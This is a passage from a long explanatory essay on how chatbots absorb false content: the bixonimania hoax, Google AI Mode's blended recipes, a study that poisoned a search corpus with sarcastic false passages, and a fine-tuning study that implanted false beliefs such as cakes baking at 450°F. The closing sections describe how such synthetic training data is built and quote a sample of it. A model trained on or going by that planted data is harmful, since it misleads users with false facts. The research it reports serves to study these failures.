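Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that developers train commercial models on Common Crawl, a non-profit's huge archive of web pages, and that whatever goes into it will come out as information. She also mentioned that chatbots take in live information from the internet. This second explanation fits the answers of April 2024 much better.

The experiment was meant to show students how training data shapes a model, but it mostly showed them how search results shape a model's answers. Developers usually need months to collect text, train a model on it and test the result. Copilot answered about four weeks after the blog posts appeared, and Perplexity gave the prevalence one day after the first paper appeared. Both products search the web. Perplexity may have found the figure in a blog post titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" rather than in the paper, but even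 a month is very short for training.

ChatGPT's case is less clear because it can answer with or without a search. In April 2024, its weights were very unlikely to contain anything about bixonimania, so if it didn't search, it was probably elaborating on what the user had typed.

By 2025 the hoax texts had been online long enough to enter the training data of new models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data increased harmful answers by 4.8%. For Reflection AI's Beam model, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, that share would be 238 million tokens, whereas the two bixonimania papers together come to a few thousand. But the misinformation in Alber's experiment had to compete with correct statements about real medicine, while almost nothing on the web contradicted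 the hoax until journalists exposed it. This made the name a data void in training as well as in search.

ChatGPT's contradictory answers in March 2026 could have come from two searches that returned different pages, or from the same model randomly choosing different words with similar probabilities. A difference in the wording of the question could also have been enough.

To settle the matter, a researcher could switch search off and ask the same model many times about bixonimania and a dozen invented names that have never been online. If its answers included blue light and the figure of one in 90,000 unprompted, but no consistent details for the other names, the model would have learned the hoax in training. Open-weight models would suit this test best because anyone can download them and run them without an internet connection. Versions whose training data ends before March 2024 would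 provide a second control. The live web is no longer much use for testing retrieval, because a search for bixonimania now returns articles explaining that it is fake. A researcher could still give a model saved copies of the papers, with and without the jokes, and compare the answers.

### The form of a research paper

The dated answers don't establish the best-known version of the story, that chatbots overlooked a plain statement that the paper was made up. Copilot's answer came 13 days before the first paper went online. Perplexity's figure appears in that paper only in the abstract, which contains none of the admissions. The "made up" sentence comes much later, in the results. Search systems often give a model short extracts instead of whole documents, so Perplexity's model may have received only a sober summary of a rare disease.

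A model that received the whole paper should have identified it as a parody. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 texts formatted as medical papers is a parody, and that a sentence admitting to fabrication is 10,000 times as likely in a parody as in a real paper. One such sentence then raises the probability of parody from 0.1% to about 91% under the mixture formula. The paper's form can outweigh its jokes only if the model fails to detect the jokes or gives them far too little weight.

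There are plausible reasons why it might. Nearly all of the first paper's roughly 1,500 words read like real research. Its admissions that the disease is invented are mostly asides. For example, it calls the disease "very rare, and made up" and then makes a routine comment about the lack of comparable studies. An assistant asked about the disease's cause, prevalence or treatment can take each answer from a sentence with no joke in it. The paper even lists two weeks of wearing blue-light glasses as a cure. Training on such a document raises a separate problem with disclaimers, which the later experiment with false baking instructions addresses.

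Omar and a partly different team tested the influence of form in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that the study used 20 models, some built for medical use, and 3.4 million prompts. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from the lead researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, mentions only nine models and more than a million prompts, perhaps because it covers only part of the tests.

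All the prompts contained false medical claims. They used three kinds of text, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*: conversations from social media and public forums, real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, and 300 simulated cases that doctors had checked. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted false claims more often in discharge notes than in social media conversations.

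This fits the idea that clinical wording makes a claim more believable to a model, but the discharge notes and the forum conversations apparently contained different false claims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Health myths on social media have usually attracted corrections, which a model may have learned in training. An unusual instruction in a discharge note has no such corrections and may also be harder to recognise as wrong.

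Another part of the study avoids this difficulty by keeping the claim the same while varying the argument for it. The team presented each claim once in neutral wording and ten more times, each time supported by a different logical fallacy. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept the claim, possibly because a bad argument works as a warning. Appeals to authority made them more likely to accept it, as did slippery-slope arguments in the pooled results. Larger models were generally harder to fool.

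The result for authority is the best support for Osmanovic Thunström's decision to invent a university and a professor. But the tests didn't include jokes, so they can't show how much absurdity would cancel the effect of a scholarly format.

### The people who missed it

Osmanovic Thunström has said the experiment was about more than mocking AI. In N1's *How a scientist of Bosnian origin tricked artificial intelligence* (2026), she describes it as a reflection of how people have forgotten to be sceptical when information comes so easily. Some people did miss the jokes. Preprints.org received the first paper, by Izgubljenovic and colleagues, on 15 April 2024 and approved it ten days later, according to the site's record.

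That November the medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. It calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the second hoax paper. The reference list gives the hoax paper's full title, including the "r-BS design". Either nobody involved had read the hoax paper closely or the citation had come from somewhere else, perhaps an AI tool.

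One careless citation is not enough evidence that people are as easy to fool as chatbots. Nobody knows how many dermatologists came across the hoax papers and dismissed them, so there is no error rate for people, and there is no proper one for the chatbots either.

The citation made the hoax harder to detect. Like ResFrac's copy of the Onion article, it repeated the claim in a more respectable source without the jokes. A chatbot could now find bixonimania in a peer-reviewed journal, in a sincere sentence next to real findings about screen time, where a satire filter would have found nothing to flag. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real, though the early answers came months before it.

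*Cureus* retracted the study on 30 March 2026, after a *Nature* reporter asked about it. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), points to three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and records that the researchers disagree with the decision. *Nature* reported the hoax on 7 April. Three days later, Preprints.org withdrew the second paper for "fabricated and non-authentic content", and it has also taken down the first. The withdrawal page still lists Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep as the authors.

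## Recipes stitched together from several cooks in Google's AI Mode

Since 2025, food bloggers have complained about recipes in Google's AI answers that seem to combine one cook's ingredients with another's instructions. The recipes sometimes carry the name of a blogger who never wrote them. Unlike the glue, rocks and bixonimania answers, they did not begin with a joke or hoax. The complaints concern both AI Overviews and AI Mode, a chatbot version of Google Search that writes longer answers.

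Adam Gallagher, who runs the recipe site Inspired Taste with Joanne Gallagher, calls recipes that AI combines from several sites "Frankenstein recipes". In NPR's *Adam Gallagher of food blog Inspired Taste discusses the dangers* (2026), he describes models taking some ingredients from his site and a few more from rivals such as Love and Lemons and Natasha's Kitchen.

These blends are borderline context-mixing failures, because recipe blogs are all the same kind of source. But the answers still present one cook's content as another's and show that mixing can do harm even when every source is sincere.

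### The Christmas cake

The numbers in a recipe depend on one another. Suppose a shallow cake needs 25 minutes at 180°C and a deep one needs 90 minutes at 150°C. Swapping the times would burn the shallow cake and leave the deep one raw, even though every number came from a recipe that works.

Something similar may have happened with a Christmas cake recipe, for which Google's AI answer gave a baking time of 3 to 4 hours at 160°C for a 6-inch cake. Search Engine Land's *Google and AI slop are ruining Thanksgiving for food bloggers*, which summarises a Bloomberg report of November 2025, quotes the food blogger Eb Gargano as saying, "You'd end up with charcoal!" Three to four hours is normal for a large, rich fruit cake in a cooler oven, so the figure could have come from a recipe for a bigger tin. But nobody has published a page that matches it, and the model could also have made it up.

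Baking time doesn't scale simply with tin size. If a cake heats like a solid cylinder, a 9-inch cake needs only about a quarter longer than a 6-inch one of the same depth, because much of the heat comes through the top and bottom. If the 9-inch cake is also 50% deeper, it needs more than twice as long as the 6-inch one. A system that takes the tin from one page and the time from another therefore has to account for depth as well as width to correct the time. Evaporation and other effects complicate the calculation for real cakes.

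Google's rule that top web results must support what an overview states would not reliably catch the mistake. Some page probably recommends a 6-inch tin, and some page certainly recommends four hours, but no competent cook would recommend the two together.

### The key lime pie

On 11 February 2026 the Gallaghers published a video in which they made key lime pie from their own recipe and from a version that AI Mode had given under their name. PPC Land, a marketing news site, lists the differences.

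| | Inspired Taste's recipe | AI Mode's version |
|---|---|---|
| Egg yolks | 5 | 5 |
| Sweetened condensed milk | 1 can | 2 cans |
| Lime juice | Included | Included, but less |
| Lime zest | Included | None |
| Sugar | Included | None |
| Cream | Included | None |
| Cook time | The couple's tested time | A different time |

PPC Land names only one specific difference in method, the cook time. In the video, the couple concluded that "other than being a pie", AI Mode's version wasn't really similar to theirs.

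AI Mode's version had half as many yolks per can of condensed milk and less than half as much lime juice. Acid from the juice helps to thicken the milk, and the yolks set in the oven, so the filling was probably sweeter and softer.

AI Mode's pie was still plausible. Condensed milk is already very sweet, so leaving out the sugar makes sense when the milk doubles, and plenty of key lime pies contain little more than condensed milk, yolks and lime juice. The Gallaghers thought the cream set their pie apart. AI Mode's version looks more like a standard pie with Inspired Taste's name on it than a combination of several cooks' recipes. That would make it mainly an error of attribution, whereas the Christmas cake would fail regardless of who was credited.

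The couple searched many times and received nearly as many different recipes. They thought some would have ended in "complete disaster" and deliberately chose an edible one. They preferred their own pie, but they had written its recipe and knew which pie was which. When Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, asked how the two compared in taste and texture, they replied that the wider problem mattered more. Although the video supports the claim that the recipes differed, it is poor evidence of how bad the AI version was.

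Gabe had already received another version in January, while trying Personal Intelligence, a feature that tailors Google's answers to a user's history. Google's system had a record that Gabe often visited Inspired Taste, and it offered a key lime pie recipe in the site's name. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Personal Intelligence Creates AI Frankenstein Recipes* (2026), Adam Gallagher points out that the recipe had too little lime juice, no cream, the wrong bake time and three yolks instead of five. The answer presented the three yolks as a secret from Inspired Taste's readers, who Gallagher said had never suggested it. Gallagher also complained that the answer didn't link to the site, but Gabe said it did include links to the source.

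### Where the mixing could happen

Suppose a system fetches two pie recipes that differ in four quantities and takes each quantity from one or the other at random. Of the 16 possible results, only two match an original recipe, and the other 14 are blends.

A model that predicted recipe text perfectly would be less likely to mix recipes. Under the mixture formula, the first quantity it wrote would raise the probability of the recipe that quantity came from, so the rest would tend to follow the same recipe. But a quantity that both recipes share, such as five yolks, doesn't help determine which one to continue. AI Overviews also summarize several pages, which is another reason the output might draw on more than one of them.

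Gallagher's account of the stitching is plausible, but he inferred it from the results. Reporters matched the glue answer to a Reddit comment by its odd quantity, but nobody has matched the pie to another site's recipe with two cans of milk, five yolks and no zest.

Another possible explanation is that the model hadn't received the page with the real quantities and filled the gap from other pages or from its weights. In March 2026 the Gallaghers complained that AI Mode was showing their photos and videos but citing only third-party sites, never their own recipe page, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Recipe Widget Sucks Searchers Into AI Frankenstein Recipes* (2026). But Gabe's answer apparently did link to the source, and it was wrong too.

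The stitching could have happened before Google's system found the recipe. PPC Land reports that detection software from the advertising company DoubleVerify classified the text of one recipe site as AI-generated. The site gets more than 3 million visits a month. If AI Mode copied a blended recipe whole from a site like that, the error would have come from the model that wrote the site's text. Such detectors make mistakes, though, and nobody has traced a particular answer from Google to such a site.

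### The evidence behind the complaints

Most of the press attention goes back to Bloomberg's report. According to Tangermann's *Thanksgiving Dinner Headed for Tragedy as Disastrous AI Recipes Devour Internet*, Bloomberg spoke with 22 independent food creators, who said that AI "recipe slop" was damaging their businesses and misleading cooks.

According to Search Engine Land's summary, the complaints also covered AI-generated food pictures on Pinterest, websites that cloned whole recipe catalogues, and summaries that answered questions about Chinese ingredients so fully that nobody needed to click. A summary like that can cost a blogger money even if it is accurate. The complaints therefore don't amount to 22 documented cases of blended recipes.

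Many creators said their traffic from Google had fallen by 30% to 80%. Carrie Forrest of Clean Eating Kitchen said she had lost 80% of her traffic and revenue in two years and had laid off her team. These creators therefore have a strong interest in showing that Google's recipes are bad. The trade publications that followed the story write for people who also depend on search traffic.

The coverage makes independent complaints look more numerous than they are. Android Authority's *Google tweaks AI Mode to highlight recipe creators* has a headline about wary food writers, but the only comment it quotes matches a post by Inspired Taste word for word.

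None of this makes the ingredient lists wrong. Anyone can compare the AI version of the pie with the Gallaghers' recipe. Gabe, who doesn't run a recipe site, got a faulty version without looking for one.

Reports from home cooks are harder to interpret. After the Gallaghers warned their readers, many replied that a recipe had failed the week before and that this "could be why", he told NPR. People may well have cooked blended recipes without noticing, because two cans of condensed milk don't look absurd the way glue does. But human-written recipes fail too, and a warning about AI could lead readers to blame it for those failures.

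No published figure shows how often AI Mode gets a recipe wrong. A researcher could estimate this by drawing a few hundred recipe searches at random, running each several times, comparing every quantity with the cited pages and cooking a sample of the results. Existing research has measured people's trust in AI recipes rather than whether the food turns out well. In a study described by Utah State University, about 43% of participants said that knowing AI had generated a recipe wouldn't affect their willingness to try it.

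### Google's reply and the changes of 2026

Google told Bloomberg that AI Overviews are "a helpful starting point" and that users still visit recipe sites. The bloggers dispute the claim about traffic with their own figures, and Google's reply doesn't address their complaint about accuracy. Someone about to cook from a recipe with quantities and a baking time is using it as more than a starting point.

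On 30 December 2025, Gabe repeated several of the searches that the Gallaghers had publicised and found that they no longer returned blended recipes, Search Engine Roundtable noted in an update.

In January 2026, some users saw a row of links to recipe sites return to the main results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Makes Recipe Results More Publisher Friendly* (2026) reports that on a search for Inspired Taste's pork loin, the AI Overview had moved down the page and listed only key ingredients. This looks like the most useful change for accuracy, because the AI Overview can't combine quantities or times wrongly if it leaves them out. But the change affected the main results page, whereas Gabe's faulty pie, which came to light a week later, was from Gemini and AI Mode.

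On 4 March, Robby Stein, a vice president for Google Search, announced that people who searched AI Mode for meal ideas such as "easy dinners for two" could now tap on a dish to see links to recipe sites and a short overview. He said that Google had "heard feedback" and had more work to do. A journalist who tried the change for Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates AI Recipe Results To Send More Traffic* had to scroll down to find the linked pictures, which looked like decoration. The Gallaghers replied to Stein the same day with a new example of a full blended recipe. They asked Google to stop showing these by default, especially on searches that name a blogger.

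On 30 June Google moved the links to the top of AI Mode's answers and added each creator's name, the recipe's rating and the number of ingredients. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Improves Links For Recipes, Again* (2026) quotes the Gallaghers calling this "a big step in the right direction". But they said a full AI recipe still appeared underneath, and AI Mode often presented it as their official one. They said it could be anything from a word-for-word copy to "wildly inaccurate". The site's writer thought the recipes were less blended than before.

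*Google AI Mode Showing Recipe Carousels For Unbranded Queries* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that by early December, AI Mode was showing recipe cards even on searches that named no blogger, such as "butter sandwich recipe". Adam Gallagher, who had been one of Google's most persistent critics on the subject, said the company seemed to be starting "to prioritize trusted recipes".

Most of these changes make it easier to reach a recipe that somebody has tested. Google hasn't announced any change to how the model combines recipes when it writes one itself.

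### Checks that might work

Better satire detection, which Google promised after the glue incident, would not fix these recipes. A system could correctly classify every page as sincere and still combine the baking time from one recipe with the tin from another.

Software might have caught the error in the Christmas cake recipe by comparing its baking time with those in other recipes for the same kind of cake in a tin of the same size. It would have to check the time and tin size together, since 6-inch tins and four-hour baking times are both common enough separately. The pie might well pass such a test, because its proportions were odd for Inspired Taste but not for key lime pie in general. Catching that error requires comparing the recipe with Inspired Taste's own page, which should be easy since the page is online and lists one can of milk.

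The simplest remedy would be to take every quantity and step from one page. This would prevent blending but would not satisfy the bloggers. The Gallaghers object even to an accurate copy with a small link, because a reader who has the full recipe has little reason to visit the site. A card that links to the recipe without reproducing it avoids both problems, provided AI Mode doesn't print its own version underneath.

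## An experiment with sarcastic passages in a search corpus

Nobody outside Google could change the pages that AI Overviews received and see whether the answers changed. In *Reading with Intent* (August 2024), Reichman, Talamadupula and colleagues reported doing this with their own search system. They added about a million sarcastic passages to the collection it searched, then measured the effect on the search results and the answers.

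### Building the corpus

The team used Natural Questions, a public set of questions people had typed into Google, and its collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each test question, a search program called GPL picked the 200 best-matching passages. This produced 971,384 different passages, many of which matched more than one question.

Meta's Llama 3 70B rewrote these passages in two ways. In one version, it kept the facts and made the tone sarcastic. For the other, it first changed some of the facts in a plain tone and then added the sarcasm. If a passage contained the answer to a test question, the team instructed the model to keep that answer in the first version and remove it in the second. The team also asked for subtle sarcasm and realistic false details, but found the sarcasm occasionally over the top.

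Eleven models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Phi-3 and Qwen2 families then answered the questions, using ten passages each time. An answer counted as correct if it contained the official answer. These models are far behind current ones, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the differences between conditions are more useful.

### Why the search returned so much sarcasm

For the search test, the team added the false sarcastic passages to the original collection, where they made up about 4.5% of the total. Three retrievers then searched the combined collection. Each one converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then ranks the passages by how similar their numbers are to the question's.

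| Retriever | Sarcastic share of top results | Of the top 5 | Of the top 20 | Of the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPL | 11.8% | 23.2% | 31.4% | 36.1% |
| LLM-Embedder | 9.7% | 15.4% | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| BGE-M3 | 16.2% | 25.5% | 27.1% | 23.4% |

Sarcastic passages were therefore two to four times as common in first place as in the collection, and four to eight times as common in the top 100. The way the team chose the passages is a likelier cause than any bias towards sarcasm in the search systems. Each sarcastic passage was a rewrite of one that GPL had already ranked in the top 200 for some test question. Most of the collection is about other things, so a million passages picked for matching the questions will be overrepresented in the results.

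The figures suggest that the rewriting made passages harder to find. Each of GPL's 200 best passages for a question now had a sarcastic version. If these versions had matched the question as well as the originals, about half of GPL's top 100 would have been sarcastic, but only 36% were. A sarcastic passage ranked first for only 12% of questions. Part of the shortfall may come from the false facts, since the rewriting deliberately removed answers from the passages that had them. The other two retrievers originally ranked different passages highest, so their expected share would be somewhat below half.

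The team would have had to add plain-toned rewrites of the same passages and compare their rankings to find out whether tone matters. Without that comparison, the experiment gives no good reason to think that retrievers rank passages higher for being sarcastic. It does show that sarcasm doesn't keep a passage out of the results when the topic fits, which is also how the article about eating rocks got onto Google's list.

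The sarcastic passages made the search only modestly worse. The share of questions with a correct passage in first place fell by 2.4 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on the retriever, and the share with a correct passage anywhere in the top 100 fell by about 1 to 2 points. Most of the sarcastic passages displaced passages that were already wrong.

### The effect on answers

The team compared four sets of passages. The table gives the eleven models' average score with an ordinary prompt and with two versions of a prompt about the writer's intent.

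| Passages given to the model | Ordinary prompt | Intent prompt, correct sarcasm labels | Intent prompt, labels from a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia text | 44.9% | 45.6% | 45.1% |
| All sarcastic, facts kept | 45.1% | 45.8% | 44.9% |
| False sarcastic passages placed just before correct ones | 39.7% | 40.9% | 40.5% |
| False sarcastic passages wherever the search ranked them | 41.2% | 42.2% | 42.0% |

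On average, sarcasm alone did not make the models worse at finding the facts, even when every passage was sarcastic. Their scores fell only when the sarcastic passages were also false, by about 4 to 5 points. Reichman and colleagues conclude that models often fail to treat sarcasm as a possible sign that a passage is inaccurate.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison lacks a set of false passages in a plain tone, so the false information alone could explain the drop. It is also not obvious that the models should have discounted the sarcastic passages, because in the second row of the table, ignoring them all would have meant losing every correct answer.

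The position of the false sarcastic passage also mattered. The smaller Llama 2 model, on which this was tested, scored 45.6% on the original text. Putting the sarcastic passage before the correct one lowered the score to 41.4%, while putting it after barely changed it (45.5%). A joke that ranks just below a good source may therefore do little damage, at least for this model, but the rocks article had no good source ranked above it.

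### Prompts about intent and neutral rewriting

The intent prompt instructed the model to consider the connotation of what it read, and each passage was labeled as sarcastic or not. With correct labels, this raised the average score by about 1 point on the sets with false passages. The smaller Llama 2 model gained more, from 41.4% to 45.5% when the false passages came first. Most of its gain came from the instruction, and the labels alone helped less.

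Much of this gain probably had little to do with sarcasm. The same Llama 2 model also improved by 4 points on the original Wikipedia text, which contains no sarcasm. Across all eleven models, the prompt added 0.7 points on the original text, compared with 1.2 and 1.0 on the two sets with false passages. The largest Qwen2 model gained nothing on either of those sets, and one of the Phi-3 models got slightly worse.

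In a follow-up, *Reading with Intent - Neutralizing Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tried removing the sarcasm instead. They trained a small Llama model to translate text between emotional tones and used it to rewrite the passages in neutral language before giving them to four of the older models. When the sarcastic passages were accurate, scores rose by an average of 2.8 points. When false passages were included, the average changed by less than half a point.

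This partly makes up for the missing plain-toned set. If the models had been using sarcasm as a warning, removing it should have made them worse, and on average it didn't. But there were large changes in both directions. On the set with false passages placed first, the smaller Llama 2 model lost 3 points and the larger one gained 4.5.

Rewriting a joke such as "add an eighth of a cup of glue" in a neutral tone keeps the instruction to add glue but removes some of the clues that the writer was joking.

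### Machine-made sarcasm and forum jokes

Llama's sarcasm was easy to recognise. The classifier that supplied the labels, a small model trained on Reddit comments, correctly sorted 96.9% of the experiment's passages into sarcastic and sincere, but only 66.9% of real Reddit comments. Some of those comments may be ambiguous even to people. *Sarcasm Detection on Reddit Using Classical Machine Learning and Feature Engineering* (2025) says this can happen when replies are shown without the comment they respond to.

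The machine-made passages were also harder to catch than real jokes because the instructions asked for subtle, realistic false details, and nothing about such a detail shows that it is false. Anyone who knows that people don't eat glue or rocks could catch the jokes about them, even without recognizing the sarcasm.

Machine-written humour may also fail to come across as intended. In *Deceptive Humor*, Reddy, Biradar and Saumya (2025) had GPT-4o write jokes based on false claims and compared machine and human labels for how obvious the satire was. Agreement was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The results of *Reading with Intent* therefore can't be applied directly to forum jokes in either direction.

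### What newer models can do when asked about satire

Models have become much better at explaining satire when asked. In an early test described in *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025), ChatGPT recognised only 28 of 50 Onion headlines as sarcastic and mislabelled 7 of 50 serious ones.

For *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) collected 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. They asked models to name the real event or habit behind each article and explain the joke. Two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, received 100 of the Betoota articles. Another model marked the answers out of 5. The OpenAI models scored between 4.9 and 5.0 for explaining the joke and between 4.1 and 4.5 for identifying its target. Four small open models, with 7 or 8 billion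 parameters, scored about 1.7 to 2.3 for identifying the target.

The larger models' results are impressive, but the prompts identified the articles as satire. The test therefore measured whether a model could explain a joke but not whether it could notice one, which a search assistant has to do first.

A second study from October 2026, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, did test detection, under much harder conditions. Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) took single sentences from Romanian news and satire sites, removed the names of people and places, and replaced some of the Romanian with English, French, German or Italian. Models had to label each sentence satirical or factual. The score, macro-F1, averages performance on the two labels, and random guessing would get about 50%.

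| Model | Training for this task | Score on the 391 checked sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | 58.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | 55.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | None | 59.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | None | 61.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Fine-tuned | 72.6% |

The 391 sentences are variants of at most 50 originals, so small differences between models mean little. Mixing languages accounts for only part of the difficulty, since GPT-5 mini scored 71.3% and GPT-6 Luna 68.1% on the larger set of ordinary Romanian sentences.

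The difference between the two studies probably has more to do with context than with the models. A whole Betoota article has a headline, characters and a story that gets sillier as it goes on. A single sentence from a satirical article, with the names removed, may contain no joke. A search assistant that works from short extracts could also lack this context. Deadpan writing makes the problem worse. In *Sarc7* (2025), when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread deadpan sarcasm, they most often took it as sincere.

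GPT-5 mini also made the opposite error, labelling between 26% and 30% of the factual mixed-language sentences as satire. A search company that limits humorous content, as Google said it would, could lose a lot of good material if its filter judged one sentence at a time.

### Recognising a joke and acting on it

A model may correctly identify a joke when asked and still use it as fact when writing a summary. The model has to consider the writer's intent to answer "Is this article satirical?", but it can answer "How many rocks should I eat?" without doing so, because the article contains a number it can repeat.

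Reichman and colleagues describe their results in these terms, but they didn't measure both abilities in the same models. Their sarcasm detector was a separate program, and they never asked the eleven models whether the passages were sarcastic.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) came closer in *The SMeL Test*. They had GPT-4o write documents in the style of seven sources, including Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan and a fan fiction site. The documents described government agencies, crimes and disasters that don't exist, so a model could know about them only from the documents. Each document included a web address showing its supposed source. In one pair, the encyclopedia entry gave an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in the fan fiction recalled reading that it was $9.5 billion.

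All the models could identify the more reliable sources when asked separately, but they did much worse when they had to act on that judgment. In one task, the only document with the answer was unreliable, and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most failed nearly every time. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. The harder task resembles a data void, such as the question about eating rocks.

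The prompts in this test explicitly warned models to ignore untrustworthy sources, so the failures can't be due only to a lack of instructions about reliability. Something else must contribute, perhaps a strong habit of answering from whatever text is supplied. The gap was much smaller, and in some cases disappeared, in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Ahdritz and Kleiman think these models do better because they can state a judgement about each source and then use it.

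The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, but a similar gap has appeared in more recent ones. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, workplace chats in which four sources disagreed about a figure. One source supported its figure with impossible statistics, such as a margin of uncertainty dozens of times too narrow for the sample size. Opus 4.5 named the flaw every time when it was shown that claim alone and asked to review it. In the chat, it questioned the margin in its reasoning in only 15% of cases, and it still endorsed the source in about two-thirds of those.

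The researchers also examined the internal activity of two open models. A simple classifier could usually identify from this activity whether the statistics in a claim were possible when the claim appeared alone, but did little better than chance when it appeared among four sources. This suggests that when the models had several sources to combine, they usually didn't check the statistics, rather than detecting the problem and then ignoring it.

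A general instruction to evaluate the sources critically made no meaningful difference. A checklist naming the exact flaws reduced reliance on the impossible statistics in three of the six models, but it reduced reliance on valid ones too. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism. That seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, whose reliance on impossible statistics fell by 0.22 and on valid ones by only 0.04, on a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the source in question. Still, developers would rarely know in advance which flaws to list.

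Usable details, such as an eighth of a cup of glue, may make the problem worse. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model had to work out the total value of 14 items without a price. It said the total couldn't be determined when the question added the irrelevant fact that the seller was born in Ohio, but answered $42 without comment when the question added an invented price of $3. The question introduced the price with "given that", so accepting it was arguably reasonable. But on another set of questions, models sometimes falsely claimed that the invented figure came from the source passage.

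None of these tests is specifically about humour. The closest example comes from one of the small models that Gupta and colleagues tested, which was given a Betoota article about a woman who stops scrolling through her phone to announce that she will read 20 books this year. The model earned full marks for explaining the satire, but in the same answer it described the fictional woman as a real person with 38,000 Instagram followers and a job in recruitment.

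The same failure can occur without search, when a model answers from its weights. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) turned satirical articles and ironic forum posts in three languages into serious questions and put them to 17 models this way. Asking for a short answer made 11 of the models significantly more likely to present the satire as fact, and accuracy fell by up to 20%. A short answer leaves little room to explain that the question is based on a joke. Google's overviews are also short, but nobody has tested whether that contributed to the errors of 2024.

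A direct test for jokes would be simple to run on current models. Researchers could give a model real satirical articles one at a time and ask whether each was sincere, then put the same articles among ordinary search results and ask a factual question. The main measure would be how often the model used an article it had already identified as a joke. If this were common, a search company could have the model judge each page separately before writing the answer. This would add a step for every page, and the model would need to see enough of the page to recognise the joke.

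## An experiment in teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

The models in Reichman's experiment received the sarcastic passages through a search, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a model is trained on false text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Believe It or Not* by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of documents that all assumed a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F (232°C) rather than 350°F (177°C). They then checked how widely the claim affected the model's answers.

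The team wanted to know whether developers could use such training to control what a model treats as true, which could be useful in safety research. It wasn't studying jokes, but the paper's appendices contain some of the most direct evidence on whether warning a model that a document is false stops it from learning the document's contents.

### Making the documents

The team used synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on many machine-written documents, all written as if the same claim were true. For each claim, the process started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model then listed types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles. It generated ideas for specific documents, wrote them and revised them once.

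This produced 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, for about $80. The team mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining.

In a typical cake example, from a version of the experiment that used chats instead of documents, someone planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for reading on oven temperatures. The assistant replies that 450°F, which would burn most cakes, is "the definitive oven temperature for cake baking". It promises a dark crust and an even rise within 45 minutes, and cites a real textbook.

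The 24 false claims came in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the model had learned before |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | News that contradicts it |
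| Later event | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing, because its training data ends earlier |

### From the documents to recipes and oven software

In this work, "belief" means how consistently a model's answers follow a claim. Asking for the right oven temperature would show only that the model could repeat its training documents, so the team also set tasks where the temperature mattered but wasn't the subject. The model had to write a web page with a sample recipe, write code to run a smart oven, and answer questions about heat safety in commercial bakeries and about bakeries' maintenance budgets, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the team discarded ambiguous answers.

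The trained models generally used the false claims in tasks like these, though much less reliably when the claims were egregious. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description, rather than on varied documents, did about as well on direct questions but used the claim far less in indirect tasks.

The models also stood by most of the claims when challenged. The team told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. One model had been trained to believe that Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights. Voters had rejected the amendment, but the model still reported that it had passed, "according to verified information". Four rounds of argument with a second model also changed little, except on some egregious claims.

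When the team put the claims in the prompt instead of training the model on them, the model used them in its tasks but abandoned them much more often under the same pressure. It may therefore be easier to argue a model out of a joke it reads on a retrieved page than one stored in its weights.

Extra reasoning didn't help much. The team gave the cake documents to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F. Across six claims, models switched positions partway through their reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

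Models trained on the egregious claims could act on a claim even when they could identify it as false, much as a model can recognise a joke and still act on it. One trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

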